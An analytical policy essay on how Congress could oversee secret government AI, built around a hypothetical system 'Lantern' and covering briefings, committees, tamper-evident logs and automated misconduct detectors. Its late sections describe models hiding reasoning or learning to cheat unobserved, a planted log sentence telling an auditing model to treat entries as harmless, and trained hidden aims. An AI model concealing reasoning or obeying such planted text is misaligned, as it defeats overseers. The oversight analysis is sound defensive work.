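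Such a duty would produce many reports. Many agencies match records to find fraud, often for good reasons, and suppliers update models every few months. Deeks notes that Congress already has few staff and limited expertise for overseeing secret activities. A narrower version could require full reports only when a system ranks people for criminal investigation, and let agencies list routine model updates together every quarter. The committees would then learn of the day 30 update up to three months late, but would still learn of the day 60 instruction within days.

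## Which legislators are told, and what secrecy lets them do

A law requiring the Justice Department to report on Lantern would also have to name the recipients. Sending the report to every member of Congress would make it more likely that someone understood the system, but also that someone leaked the information. Telling only eight members would lower the risk of a leak, but those eight would have to judge Lantern by themselves and could not explain to their colleagues why it should stop.

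### Four kinds of recipient

Members of Congress can see classified information because of their office, without a security clearance. House members must first swear not to disclose it, and in practice the executive decides what to show. Staff do need clearances, and a senator who sits on four committees relies on them to read the documents and notice what is missing.

| Recipient | Who attends | Cleared staff | Notes | What a member who objects can do next |
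|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chamber | Every senator or every representative | Usually few or none | Stay in a secure room | Argue and vote, without citing the secret in public |
| Standing committee, such as Judiciary or Armed Services | Its members | Yes | Stay in secure storage | Question officials, amend bills, ask for a subpoena |
| Intelligence committee | Its members | Yes | Stay in the committee's secure rooms | All of that, and call for a vote on publication |
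| Gang of Eight | Four leaders from each party | By custom, no | By custom, no | Complain privately to the president or the other seven |

Briefings for a whole chamber reach everyone who will vote, but officials rarely go into detail in front of a hundred senators. In 2023 the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group held three briefings on AI, the last of which was the first classified AI briefing for all senators. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, then held nine "AI Insight Forums" closed to the press and public. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) complain that the Senate never released a full record of what technology executives told senators there. Most of that discussion concerned policy, so there was little reason to hold it in private.

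A committee can also keep information the executive has provided from the rest of the chamber. In February 2011 the Obama administration sent both intelligence committees a paper on the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, so that other members could read it before voting to renew the law used to justify the collection. The Senate committee let senators see the paper. The House committee held briefings but did not offer the paper to representatives, dozens of whom had taken office only that January.

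Standing committees write the laws, and their members know the agencies, but each committee sees only its own part of the government. Lantern would draw on records from several agencies, which answer to different committees. The majority party can also decide which committee hears a witness. *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out of Jensen Huang* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reports that House Republicans kept the Intelligence Committee out of a closed briefing with Nvidia's chief executive on December 1. Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat, said the committee was best placed to ask how advanced chips had reached China because it receives regular intelligence briefings. Huang is a company executive, but a majority could use the same power to keep informed colleagues away from a government official.

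The Senate's intelligence committee partly solves the problem of divided knowledge. Its founding resolution, S. Res. 400 of 1976, reserves seats for members of the Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Judiciary committees. The majority party has only one more seat than the minority, whatever its margin in the Senate, and the vice chair comes from the minority. The committee also writes the yearly bill that authorises intelligence spending, so a majority of its members can try to stop a programme without describing it in public.

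Since 2010, a president who shows a covert action finding only to the Gang of Eight has had to give the eight his reasons in writing and give the other members of the intelligence committees a general description of the finding. Every 180 days he must either let those members see the finding or explain again why he will not. The statute does not forbid legislators from taking notes or bringing staff. The executive branch imposes those limits by custom, so Congress could end them and still let the president restrict who is told.

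Half of the eight belong to the opposition, but that helps only if the president tells them. Before the air strikes on Iran in June 2025, the White House informed the Republican leaders of both chambers. Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, were not told until afterwards. No law required Trump to tell them earlier, because the strikes were an open military operation, not a covert action.

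A private complaint sometimes works. In 2004 *Time* magazine reported that the White House had scaled back a secret plan to help favoured candidates in Iraq's election after Nancy Pelosi, then the House minority leader, protested. She could see what was wrong with that plan without expert help, but a legislator may need such help to object to an AI system.

### Senator Rockefeller's letter

On July 17, 2003, Vice President Dick Cheney briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller, the intelligence committee's senior Democrat, on a programme that President George W. Bush had authorised in October 2001. The National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting Americans' international calls and emails, and records of many others, without court warrants. Rockefeller could not discuss the programme with his staff. In a handwritten letter to Cheney that day, he said he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and felt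 "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities." He put a copy in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure rooms so he could later prove that he had raised concerns.

The letter compared the programme to Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research project that aimed to find terrorists by searching merged databases of personal records. Newspapers had written about the Pentagon project for months, members of both parties could argue about it in public, and Congress cut off its funding in September 2003. The NSA's programme continued, and only a few people in Congress knew it existed.

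Rockefeller published his letter in December 2005, after the *New York Times* had revealed the programme. Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, replied that a senator has plenty of ways to influence the executive and that Rockefeller was feigning helplessness. Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA at the time, later told inspectors general that no member had ever suggested in a briefing that he stop the programme. Roberts had a point, since Rockefeller's letter did not ask Cheney to end anything, and he could have pressed the other leaders or held up unrelated bills. But Rockefeller could not assess the programme, and he could not have told his colleagues what he was objecting to.

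The ban on notes also left members unable to prove what they had said. In March 2004, when the Justice Department refused to certify that part of the programme was lawful, the White House called in congressional leaders. Alberto Gonzales, who was the president's counsel at the time, testified in 2007 that they had agreed the programme should continue. Rockefeller, Pelosi and Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader in the Senate, denied it. Gonzales had written up the meeting a few days afterwards, on Bush's instructions, but the legislators had no record of their own.

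Limiting the briefings to the Gang of Eight may itself have been unlawful. In January 2006 the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, pointed out that the law allows such limited briefings for covert actions, and that collecting intelligence usually isn't a covert action. If the program wasn't one, Bush should have told both full intelligence committees. The administration could answer that the duty to keep the committees "fully and currently informed" must be carried out with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods. A president could make the same argument about AI surveillance.

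### Senator Wyden's question

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon had the cleared staff, documents and informed colleagues that Rockefeller lacked. As a member of the intelligence committee, he knew by 2011 that the government was using a secret interpretation of the Patriot Act to collect the phone records of most Americans. He and Senator Mark Udall warned on the Senate floor that people would be stunned and angry when they found out, but could not say what the interpretation was.

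On March 12, 2013, at a public hearing, Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. His office had sent Clapper the question a day earlier. Clapper answered "No, sir," and then "Not wittingly." Wyden's staff later invited him to correct the answer, but he declined. Senators who knew about the secret programme could tell that the answer was false, but they could not explain why without disclosing the programme. In June, newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. Clapper then told the committee that his answer had been "clearly erroneous", but prosecutors never charged him.

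Once the public knew about the programme, Wyden's side could argue openly. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the Patriot Act had never authorised the collection, and Congress passed a law ending it. But secrecy had been only one obstacle, because most of Wyden's informed colleagues also disagreed with him. In October 2013, when the programme was already public, the intelligence committee voted 11 to 4 for a bill that would have kept it. Colleagues might also disagree with a member who objects to the use of an AI system, and that member would then need to be able to persuade people outside the committee.

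### Lawful ways to tell others

The Constitution says that members of Congress shall not be questioned "in any other Place" for any speech or debate in either chamber. In June 1971 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska used this immunity to release the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. He called a meeting of his subcommittee on public buildings, read some of the papers aloud, and put the rest into its record. A year later, in *Gravel v. United States*, the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that no prosecutor could question him or his aide about the meeting. The immunity did not cover his arrangement with a private publisher, or whoever had supplied the papers.

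A senator could therefore read Lantern's search instructions aloud in the chamber without fear of prison. The Senate could still censure her, or expel her by a two-thirds vote, and agencies might stop briefing her. The official who gave her the instructions could go to prison. Gravel was not on an intelligence committee, so he had little access to lose. Wyden had the same immunity in 2013, but if he had used it, he would probably have lost his committee seat and his access to information about every other programme.

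Section 8 of S. Res. 400 gives the Senate a way to publish classified information over the president's objection:

1. Any member of the intelligence committee can demand a vote on publication, which the committee must hold within five days.
2. If a majority favours publication, the committee notifies the president and waits five days.
3. The committee may then publish, unless the president personally objects in writing and certifies that the threat to the national interest outweighs the public's interest in knowing.
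4. If he objects, a majority of the committee can refer the matter to the full Senate, which debates it in secret and votes in public.

One senator can start this process, but finishing it takes majority votes. The Senate has never used it to overrule a president. In 2013, Wyden would almost certainly have lost at the second step.

The House has a similar rule, and a committee majority loyal to the president can use it to release secrets that help him. In the best-known case, in January 2018, the Republican majority on the House Intelligence Committee voted to publish a memo accusing the FBI of misleading a court to obtain surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser. Trump did not object, and the memo came out within days. He did object when the committee voted unanimously to publish the Democrats' rebuttal, which appeared two weeks later with parts removed.

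A senator who wants only to inform her colleagues can do so more easily in a closed session. Under Senate Rule XXI, one senator can move to close the doors, and if a second supports the motion, the public must leave. S. Res. 400 expressly lets intelligence committee members share secrets there. In November 2005 Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, used the rule without warning to demand progress on a stalled inquiry into prewar intelligence on Iraq. The Republicans were furious, but they agreed within hours to have a group of six senators report on the delay. This is probably the most useful existing procedure for a minority with a secret it cannot publish.

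Legislators can also ask for reports they can quote. In August, Warner joined four other Democrats in a letter about how the administration judges the security risks of new AI models. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) describes the government's standards as opaque. In the letter, published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), they asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex only if necessary. Although Warner belongs to the Gang of Eight, he had reason to want an answer he could discuss with the other 99 senators.

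### The atomic precedent

Congress has faced a secret and dangerous technology before. During the Second World War, the War Department hid the atomic bomb's funding in larger budget items. Senator Harry Truman, who led an investigation into military spending, asked about the project's huge plants in 1943. Secretary of War Henry Stimson telephoned him in June and asked him to stop inquiring, and Truman agreed.

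By early 1944 the Manhattan Project, which eventually cost about $2 billion, needed more money than the War Department could hide. In February Stimson and two colleagues briefed three House leaders, and in June they briefed four senators. These seven arranged for Congress to approve the funds without asking what they were for. When a few members of the House Appropriations Committee grew restless, the Army took them to see the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in 1945. None of these legislators had any part in deciding how to use the bomb. Truman did not learn the project's full purpose until he became president.

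After the war Congress wanted a permanent role. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in charge of the technology and created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee it. The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five members from either chamber could belong to the same party. The commission had to keep the committee fully and currently informed, and from 1954 the Department of Defense had to do the same.

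The Joint Committee also had powers that no joint committee has today. Both chambers sent it nearly all bills on atomic energy, and it could send them back to the chambers for a vote. It could issue subpoenas and hire its own experts. It eventually authorised the commission's whole budget, and agreements to share nuclear technology with other countries had to be submitted to it for a waiting period. In *Government of the Atom* (1963), Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal judged it probably the most powerful committee in the history of Congress.

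In the first years, most of its members preferred not to learn how many bombs the country had, for fear that someone would let the number slip. Brien McMahon, the senator who had written the 1946 act, complained in 1949 that members were making defence decisions without this basic fact.

Critics later charged that the committee promoted what it was supposed to oversee, and good evidence supports them. McMahon campaigned for the hydrogen bomb. The committee pushed for a nuclear-powered bomber, which President Kennedy cancelled in 1961 after the government had spent about $1 billion without flying one on nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, named after two committee members, limited what reactor owners would pay after an accident. Several members came from states with large atomic sites, including New Mexico, Washington and Tennessee. Few legislators outside the committee knew enough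 to argue with its members.

The committee did show some independence, though. In 1957 and 1959 it held long public hearings on radioactive fallout, which gave Americans much of what they knew about the dangers of weapons tests. It also criticised the commission often, though usually for moving too slowly. In 1974 Congress broke up the commission because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1977 Congress abolished the Joint Committee and divided its work among other committees.

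The committee's bias came from giving one small group control of oversight, the budget and legislation for an industry its members wanted to see grow, while secrecy kept potential critics ignorant. Its access to information did not cause the bias, and an AI committee could have the same right to information without those other conditions.

### Germany and the United Kingdom

A parliamentary majority that supports the government may also control the committee that oversees the government's secrets. Germany and Britain each give a small body special access but limit it in different ways.

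| | Germany: Parliamentary Control Panel | United Kingdom: Intelligence and Security Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, elects each member by an absolute majority | The prime minister nominates nine members of the two houses after consulting the opposition leader, and each house votes |
| Access | Can demand files and data, question staff and enter the intelligence services' premises | Can request information, but ministers may refuse sensitive material |
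| Publication | Two-thirds of the members present can release an assessment of a particular event | The prime minister can remove passages that would harm the agencies' work |

The German panel has the stronger right of access. The government must inform it of the services' general activities and of especially important events, without being asked. The government can withhold some material, for example to protect a foreign partner's secrets, but the panel can challenge a refusal in the Federal Constitutional Court. Members may get help from cleared staff of their parliamentary groups. After it emerged in 2015 that the foreign intelligence service had spied on European allies, the Bundestag gave the panel a permanent commissioner to investigate on its behalf.

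The German system's weakness is that it depends on large majorities. The panel can go to court only if two-thirds of its members agree, so the governing parties can usually block a case. The Bundestag can also keep unwelcome parties off the panel. In 2025 it rejected the candidates of the far-right Alternative for Germany and the Left party, leaving both opposition parties with no member overseeing the intelligence services. Supporters of excluding Alternative for Germany say that the domestic intelligence service was investigating the party itself. That is a serious reason, but a less scrupulous majority could use the same vote to exclude any effective critic.

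The British committee has less protection from the government. In 2018 it ended an inquiry into the mistreatment of detainees because the government would not let it question the officers it wanted to. In October 2019 it sent Prime Minister Boris Johnson a finished report on Russian interference. He did not clear it for publication before the December election, and the new parliament had no committee that could publish it until July 2020. Voters in that election therefore could not read the report's criticism of ministers for failing to look for Russian interference in the 2016 Brexit referendum.

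In the same month, the new committee successfully resisted the government's choice of chair. Johnson's government wanted Chris Grayling, a former minister, but Julian Lewis, another Conservative, won with opposition votes, and his party suspended him. The committee published the Russia report six days later. The prime minister nominates the committee's members, but by law they elect their own chair, which allowed them to reject Grayling.

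Neither body would naturally receive a report on Lantern, because both oversee intelligence services and Lantern belongs to law enforcement. A similar body for AI would need a remit defined by the technology or the data, regardless of which agency used it.

### Does Congress leak?

Presidents who tell few legislators usually say that Congress leaks. Trump said so in January, after American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, without notice to Congress. If a legislator reveals, for example, that the military has a way into a foreign network, the foreign government will close it, and spies or soldiers who depended on it may die.

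Some evidence supports the presidents' concern about leaks. In October 2001 Bush restricted secret briefings to eight congressional leaders after the *Washington Post* reported what officials had told members about the risk of another attack, but he relented within days. In June 2002 journalists learned of two NSA intercepts shortly after officials had described them to a closed congressional inquiry. The FBI investigated, but nobody was charged. James Wolfe, the Senate intelligence committee's director of security, pleaded guilty in 2018 to lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters.

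Even the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had a good reputation for secrecy, was involved in a serious loss. In 1953, the physicist John Wheeler took an overnight train and mislaid pages about the hydrogen bomb from a history the committee's staff had written, and nobody ever found them.

Leaks also come from the executive branch and its contractors, including the largest known disclosures. Snowden, for example, worked for an NSA contractor. In 1987 Oliver North, a White House aide, told Congress that he had hidden the Iran-Contra affair from it partly because members leaked, and cited news stories about the capture of hijackers in 1985. *Newsweek* then revealed that North had been one of its sources for those stories. In March 2025 Hegseth posted the timing of air strikes on Yemen in a group chat to which a colleague had accidentally added a journalist.

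These cases do not prove that Congress is better at keeping secrets. Several million people hold clearances, and nearly all of them work for the executive branch or its contractors, so most leaks should be expected to come from there. Investigators also fail to identify many leakers. But the legislators who knew of Bush's surveillance programme kept it secret for four years. One of the newspaper's sources was a Justice Department lawyer who later identified himself.

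The risk also depends on what the report contains. A committee checking Lantern would need its selection criteria, its instructions and the names it produced. The names would need to stay secret to protect the people listed, but publishing an instruction to search only opposition donors would harm only the officials responsible. The case for telling very few legislators is much stronger for a planned cyberattack than for AI that the government uses on its own citizens.

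### Proposals for a committee on AI

Several senators now want a new committee for AI. In September, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, from the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, called for a special panel with leaders from both parties and subpoena power. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) describes a similar request from Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico. Luján argued that AI does not fit within any one committee's work, and that informal working groups cannot build the expertise of a lasting institution. He did not specify who would sit on the committee or exactly what it would oversee.

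The idea became more serious after Democrats won majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. On November 19 John Hickenlooper (2026) of Colorado wrote to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, proposing a select committee with enough "power and resources" to keep up with AI. He added that the committee would help position Democrats as the party Americans trust on AI. That argument may win votes among Democrats, but it will do little to persuade Republicans that the committee would be neutral.

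Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was challenging Schumer for the leadership, preferred a joint committee of both chambers. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026) lists it as one of three steps in his plan, along with passing bipartisan AI bills and strengthening oversight by the existing committees. The joint committee would leave legislation to the existing committees, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026). It would therefore avoid the concentration of power that helped turn the atomic committee into a promoter, but would also lack that committee's authority over budgets and bills.

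Committee leaders have reasons to resist a select committee on AI. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* quotes Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, saying that taking AI away from committees like his "makes no sense". Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details, and Bernie Sanders, who is expected to lead another committee, did not endorse the plan. Part of this is defence of territory, but a select committee without the power to write bills would need these chairs to act on its findings, so they could make it useless by ignoring it.

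Schumer won the leadership vote on December 1. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that he had not said whether he supported a joint committee. As of December 4, senators had not decided whether to create a committee of their own, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The position in the House is less clear. Solender and Curi write that Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, is creating a select committee on AI, but Lau and colleagues cite a report that future committee chairs were lobbying him against one.

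The House also has a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members from both parties. It plans to respond quickly when AI systems fail, drawing on members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. A caucus is a voluntary group that cannot issue subpoenas and has no right to secret information, so it would depend on what those contacts chose to share.

Nearly all of these proposals are about AI companies. Hickenlooper's letter does not mention the government's own use of AI. Gallego wants his committee to study safeguards while keeping the United States in the lead, a double task similar to the atomic committee's. To oversee executive misconduct, a new committee would need explicit jurisdiction over federal agencies' AI, including systems like Lantern that no intelligence committee sees. It would also need cleared staff, seats for members of the committees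 that oversee those agencies, and a right for any member to force a vote on publication.

The Senate could give a select committee all of this by a simple resolution, which Trump cannot veto. A joint committee would need the agreement of both chambers. Only a law, however, could require agencies to report to either committee. When the Senate created its intelligence committee in 1976, it could state in S. Res. 400 only that agencies *should* keep the committee informed. Presidential orders imposed the duty until Congress made it law in 1980.

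## How legislators could inspect AI systems and their records

A committee with cleared staff and authority over Lantern would still need to know what to ask for. If it asked the Justice Department for all documents about the system, it might receive contracts, slides and a privacy assessment, all accurate, but never see the instruction to search only opposition donors, which might be a single line in a settings file.

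### What to ask for

A government AI system consists of a model, the instructions an agency gives it, the databases it can access and the people allowed to use it. Officials can change any of these without changing the others, so an inspector needs records of all four.

| Record | What it reveals | What it would reveal about Lantern |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of systems | Which AI systems an agency runs, and why | That Lantern exists |
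| Model specification | The rules the developer trained the model to follow | Whether the model should refuse to target people for their politics |
| Operating instructions | What the agency told the model to do in this job | The order to search only opposition donors |
| Test results | How the system behaved in trials | Whether anyone checked that its rankings were fair |
| Access permissions | Who can use the system, and which data it can reach | Which officials could have given the order |
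| Usage logs | What people asked for and what the system did | Whose records Lantern searched, and when |
| Change history | When anyone altered any of the above | The new model on day 30 and the new instruction on day 60 |

American civilian agencies already publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, which listed more than 1,700 in 2024. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish one. An inventory usually gives each system only a few lines, and an entry such as "Finds leads for investigators in existing federal records" would describe Lantern accurately both before and after day 60.

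A model specification, sometimes called a constitution, describes how a model should behave. Forethought wants developers to show the full specification of a military system to several outside parties and to publish a redacted version. A model may not follow its specification, so developers should also publish how well it complies. Some of the guidance in a specification relies on the model's judgment rather than fixed rules. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) compares assessing such a model to a confirmation hearing, where senators consider a nominee's past conduct and character because no checklist would cover everything.

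Test results are useful only if the agency deploys the system it tested. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Forethought suggests taking a digital fingerprint of a model immediately after training and keeping it in several safe places. If the fingerprint of the model in use matches, nobody has altered the model since training. An inspector would also need a fingerprint of the model's instructions. Lantern's model would still have matched on day 60, because the official had changed only its instructions.

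O'Keefe lists what an agency should disclose before deploying AI in a sensitive function. The list includes much of what is in the table, plus the modifications the agency may make without asking permission again. For example, an agency might be allowed to fix security flaws but not to adapt the system for a riskier job. An inspector could then compare the system's change history with the permitted modifications.

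Legislators can also ask suppliers some of these questions. In a March letter, the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) asked AI companies for the results of any training or testing concerning surveillance of Americans, and asked whether their contracts required human supervision of autonomous strikes. Suppliers can describe their tests and contracts, but they often know little about what an agency does with a model. According to Forethought, government contracts often require zero data retention, so the supplier keeps no copy of the prompts or answers. This protects government secrets from the supplier's staff and from hackers, but it can leave the agency with the only record.

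### A log that shows tampering

Usage logs reveal the most, but an agency's administrators can edit them. A tamper-evident log lets an inspector detect later deletions and alterations. Such logs rely on a hash function, a mathematical procedure that turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always produces the same string, and changing one letter produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that produce the same string.

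The log works as follows:

1. When someone uses the AI system, software writes an entry with the time, the user, the instruction, the model version and the result.
2. The software joins this entry to the hash of the previous entry and computes a hash of the two together. In symbols, h(n) = H(entry n, h(n−1)), where H is the hash function.
3. It stores the new hash, which goes into the calculation for the next entry.
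4. At fixed intervals, say every hour, it sends the latest hash to someone outside the executive, such as a committee clerk.
5. An inspector later recomputes every hash from the first entry onward and compares the results with the clerk's copies.

Suppose an official rewrites the entry recording the day 60 instruction so that it shows a routine search. The hashes here are invented and much shorter than real ones.

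| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Hash after the official rewrites entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 59: Lantern ranks all records | 4f1a | 4f1a |
| 2 | Day 60: new instruction, search opposition donors only | c93b | 07de |
| 3 | Day 60: search returns 412 names | 8e20 | b5f6 |
| 4 | Day 61: agents open 30 investigations | 1d77 | 62ac |

The change to entry 2 alters every later hash, but the official can recompute them all within minutes and make the log consistent again. An inspector who had only the log would not notice the change. The clerk's record reveals it, because the clerk received 1d77 on day 61 and the rewritten log produces 62ac.

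This technique dates back to at least 1995, when Surety, which certified the dates of digital documents, began publishing a hash covering its customers' files each week in the *New York Times*. To backdate a document, a forger would have had to change every library's copy of the newspaper.

The clerk would not need a security clearance, because nobody can work backward from a hash to the text. Someone could guess a short entry and test the guess against its hash, but adding a random number to each entry before hashing prevents that. The log would also be fairly easy to store. If a system takes 10 million actions a day and each entry needs 5 kilobytes, about two pages of plain text, the log grows by 50 gigabytes a day, or about 18 terabytes a year, which fits on a few ordinary disks.

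A mismatch proves that someone changed the log, but the original text can be recovered only if someone outside the agency holds a copy of the entries. An official can also alter entries written since the last hourly hash without detection, as long as they do so before the next one.

The log also cannot show actions it never recorded. For example, an official could run a second copy of the model on a server with no logging. Nor does the log show whether an entry was true when written. If the official gives "counterterrorism" as the purpose of a search for donors, the chain will preserve the false entry unchanged.

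Inspectors can catch some missing entries by comparing the log with records that other people keep. Lantern queries tax, travel and benefit databases at other agencies. If the tax agency counted 40,000 queries from Lantern in a week and Lantern's log contains 39,000, someone has to explain the other 1,000. Inspectors can also compare the log with bills for computing time. These comparisons work less well if one department controls all the databases and servers.

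Forethought wants Congress to require comprehensive logs of government AI use and to designate them as federal records. Under the Federal Records Act, agencies may destroy records only on a schedule that the Archivist of the United States has approved, and deliberate unlawful destruction is a crime. The public could also request the logs under the Freedom of Information Act, though agencies could withhold secret or private information.

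The designation alone would not be enough. Existing schedules let agencies destroy "transitory" records as soon as they no longer need them, and an agency might put AI logs in that category, so Congress should specify in the law how many years agencies must keep the logs. The president can also fire the Archivist, as Trump did in February 2025. The Act does not cover the president's own staff, whose records fall under a separate law that gives him much more control.

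### When the CIA hosted the Senate's evidence

In March 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee voted 14 to 1 to study how the CIA had detained and interrogated terrorism suspects after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The agency did not want to send its records to the Senate, so the committee's staff read them in a building the CIA leased in northern Virginia, on a computer network the agency set up and ran. The committee had its own section of the network, and the two sides agreed that the only CIA employees who could enter it were technicians. The agency eventually supplied more than six million pages, without an index.

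In 2010 the staff noticed that documents had disappeared. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, told the Senate in March 2014 that CIA personnel had removed about 870 documents or pages in February 2010 and about 50 more in May. By her account, the agency first denied removing them, then blamed its computer contractors, then said that the White House had ordered the removal. The White House denied this, and the agency apologised.

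The staff also found drafts of an internal CIA review of the same records. According to Feinstein, the review reached the same conclusions as the committee on points that the CIA officially disputed in 2013. Those drafts later became unavailable on the network too, but the staff had printed some and took them to the committee's secure rooms in the Senate. The CIA searched the committee's section of the network because it suspected that the staff had obtained the drafts improperly. In July 2014, the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed that section or arranged access to it, and that the agency had read some of the staff's emails. John Brennan, the CIA's director, apologised to Feinstein, but a board he appointed later cleared the five employees.

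The CIA had some reason to keep the records in its own building, since they named undercover officers and foreign partners. The committee was still able to publish a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014. But its staff noticed that documents had been removed only because they remembered reading them. Nobody would remember one missing entry among the 10 million that an AI system might produce in a day. An agency that runs the network investigators use can also see their searches and learn what they suspect.

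If the committee had held hashes of the files, it could have proved at once which ones were missing, but it could not have recovered them. Congress could protect an AI log by keeping an encrypted copy while the agency keeps the key. The executive could not then delete the copy, and legislators could not read it until the agency agreed or a court ordered it to hand over the key. The agency could still make the copy unreadable by destroying the key, so a court should hold a spare. An archive of these logs would give foreign spies another target, which is a good reason to limit it to systems that affect people's liberty or use force.

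### Automatic flags and the problem of volume

No committee could read these logs line by line. Forethought proposes software that would automatically report suspicious AI behaviour to an oversight body, ideally a congressional committee or a court like the one that approves intelligence surveillance in secret. The Lawfare article considers whether government AI could send designated committees updates in real time, or report misconduct to Congress on its own. The monitor in the national security version of Claude already scores prompts for risk, so the basic technology exists.

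A detector's flags are useful only if someone can check them. Suppose an agency's AI takes 10 million actions a day, of which 10 are improper, and a detector flags 90% of the improper actions and 0.1% of the proper ones. Each day it would flag 9 improper actions and about 10,000 proper ones. If it wrongly flagged only one proper action in a million, there would be about 10 false alarms a day.

| | Wrongly flags 0.1% | Wrongly flags one in a million |
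|---|---|---|
| Improper actions caught each day | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| False alarms each day | About 10,000 | About 10 |
| Share of alarms that are real | About 1 in 1,100 | About 1 in 2 |
| Reviewers needed, at 10 minutes an alarm | About 210 | One, for just over three hours |

Reviewers using the less accurate detector would spend nearly all their time on innocent searches and would probably start dismissing alarms without reading them. One employee could investigate every alarm from the more accurate detector in a morning.

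A stricter detector usually misses more abuse, but a committee can accept that if the abuse is repeated. Even if the detector caught only one improper action in ten, it would find about one a day among ten false alarms, and the committee would learn of the abuse within the week. For repeated misconduct, a low false-alarm rate matters more than a high catch rate. This does not hold for a single grave act, such as an order to break into a rival politician's email, because the detector has only one chance to catch it.

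Agencies could also pass each alarm to a second detector. If it were as accurate as the first, wrongly flagging 0.1% of proper actions, and its mistakes were independent of the first's, the two together would wrongly flag one proper action in a million. They would catch 81% of improper actions, or about 8 of the 10. In practice, detectors trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, so the reduction in false alarms would be smaller.

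Overseers would have to verify these rates themselves. To be 95% confident that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one proper action in a million, they would need to run it on about three million proper actions without a false alarm. To measure how much it catches, they could plant improper requests and count how many it flags. The agency should not control the settings alone, because it could make the detector so sensitive that the committee gets more alarms than it can review, or so lenient that the committee gets none.

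Some misconduct becomes visible only as a pattern over many sessions, as Forethought's report on coups notes. The report recommends reviewing logs together with information about each user's role and duties. For example, a search of one donor's tax records looks like any other search, but ten thousand searches that include no member of the governing party would suggest political targeting.

People would have much less to read if they reviewed only changes to the system's instructions and let software check its actions. Lantern may run a million searches a day, but officials might rewrite its instructions only a few times a month. A staff member could read every new version in an afternoon, and on day 60 she would see the order about donors in plain English. Officials could evade her by typing improper requests one at a time instead of changing the standing instructions, so the detector would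 still be needed.

The software should send its flags to both parties' committee staff at the same time, because a chair from the president's party can ignore flags that go only to the chair. A president would probably object that automatic reports take away his control over secrets, as earlier presidents did when Congress let intelligence employees report to it directly. Many of the flagged records would also include innocent people, whose names should stay hidden until a reviewer has reason to look.

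### How far AI can check AI

The reasoning that many models write out before they answer is useful evidence, but it can leave things out. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints in exam questions and found that models often used a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. The same year, researchers at OpenAI penalised a model for writing about cheating, and it learned to cheat without writing about it. An agency that trained its AI to keep embarrassing reasoning out of the record might therefore hide misconduct without reducing it.

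This hardly matters for Lantern, because the misconduct lies in an official's order, which the log would contain even if the model's reasoning were unreliable. Legislators need to rely on the reasoning only when they suspect the model itself, for example of having a secret loyalty that someone trained into it.

AI auditors can search more text than any human team, but they make mistakes, and people can deceive them. An official might hide a sentence in a log entry telling the auditing model to treat the entry as harmless, and models sometimes follow such instructions. If the same company built the auditor and the system it inspects, both could have the same flaws or hidden loyalties. Using a model from a different company reduces these risks.

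Access also affects what auditors find. In another experiment from 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. One experiment with a deliberately altered model is limited evidence, but it supports Forethought's recommendation that auditors see the model's internals and training data, and ideally the code that produced it. A committee that received only a login to Lantern could test its behaviour but might miss something hidden in the model.

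For now, legislators should treat an AI auditor as a source of leads. A staff member who follows a lead to a logged instruction has evidence she can show colleagues, whether or not they trust the software that found it.

### Findings without secrets

The Lawfare group asks whether AI could audit the executive's systems without revealing sensitive information. In one arrangement, a committee and an agency would agree on auditing software and both inspect its code. The agency would run the software inside its own secure network. The software would read the full log but send out only the answer to a question. For example, the committee might ask what share of the people Lantern selected since day 60 had donated to the opposition. The answer, 100%, would not reveal anyone's name or any investigative method.

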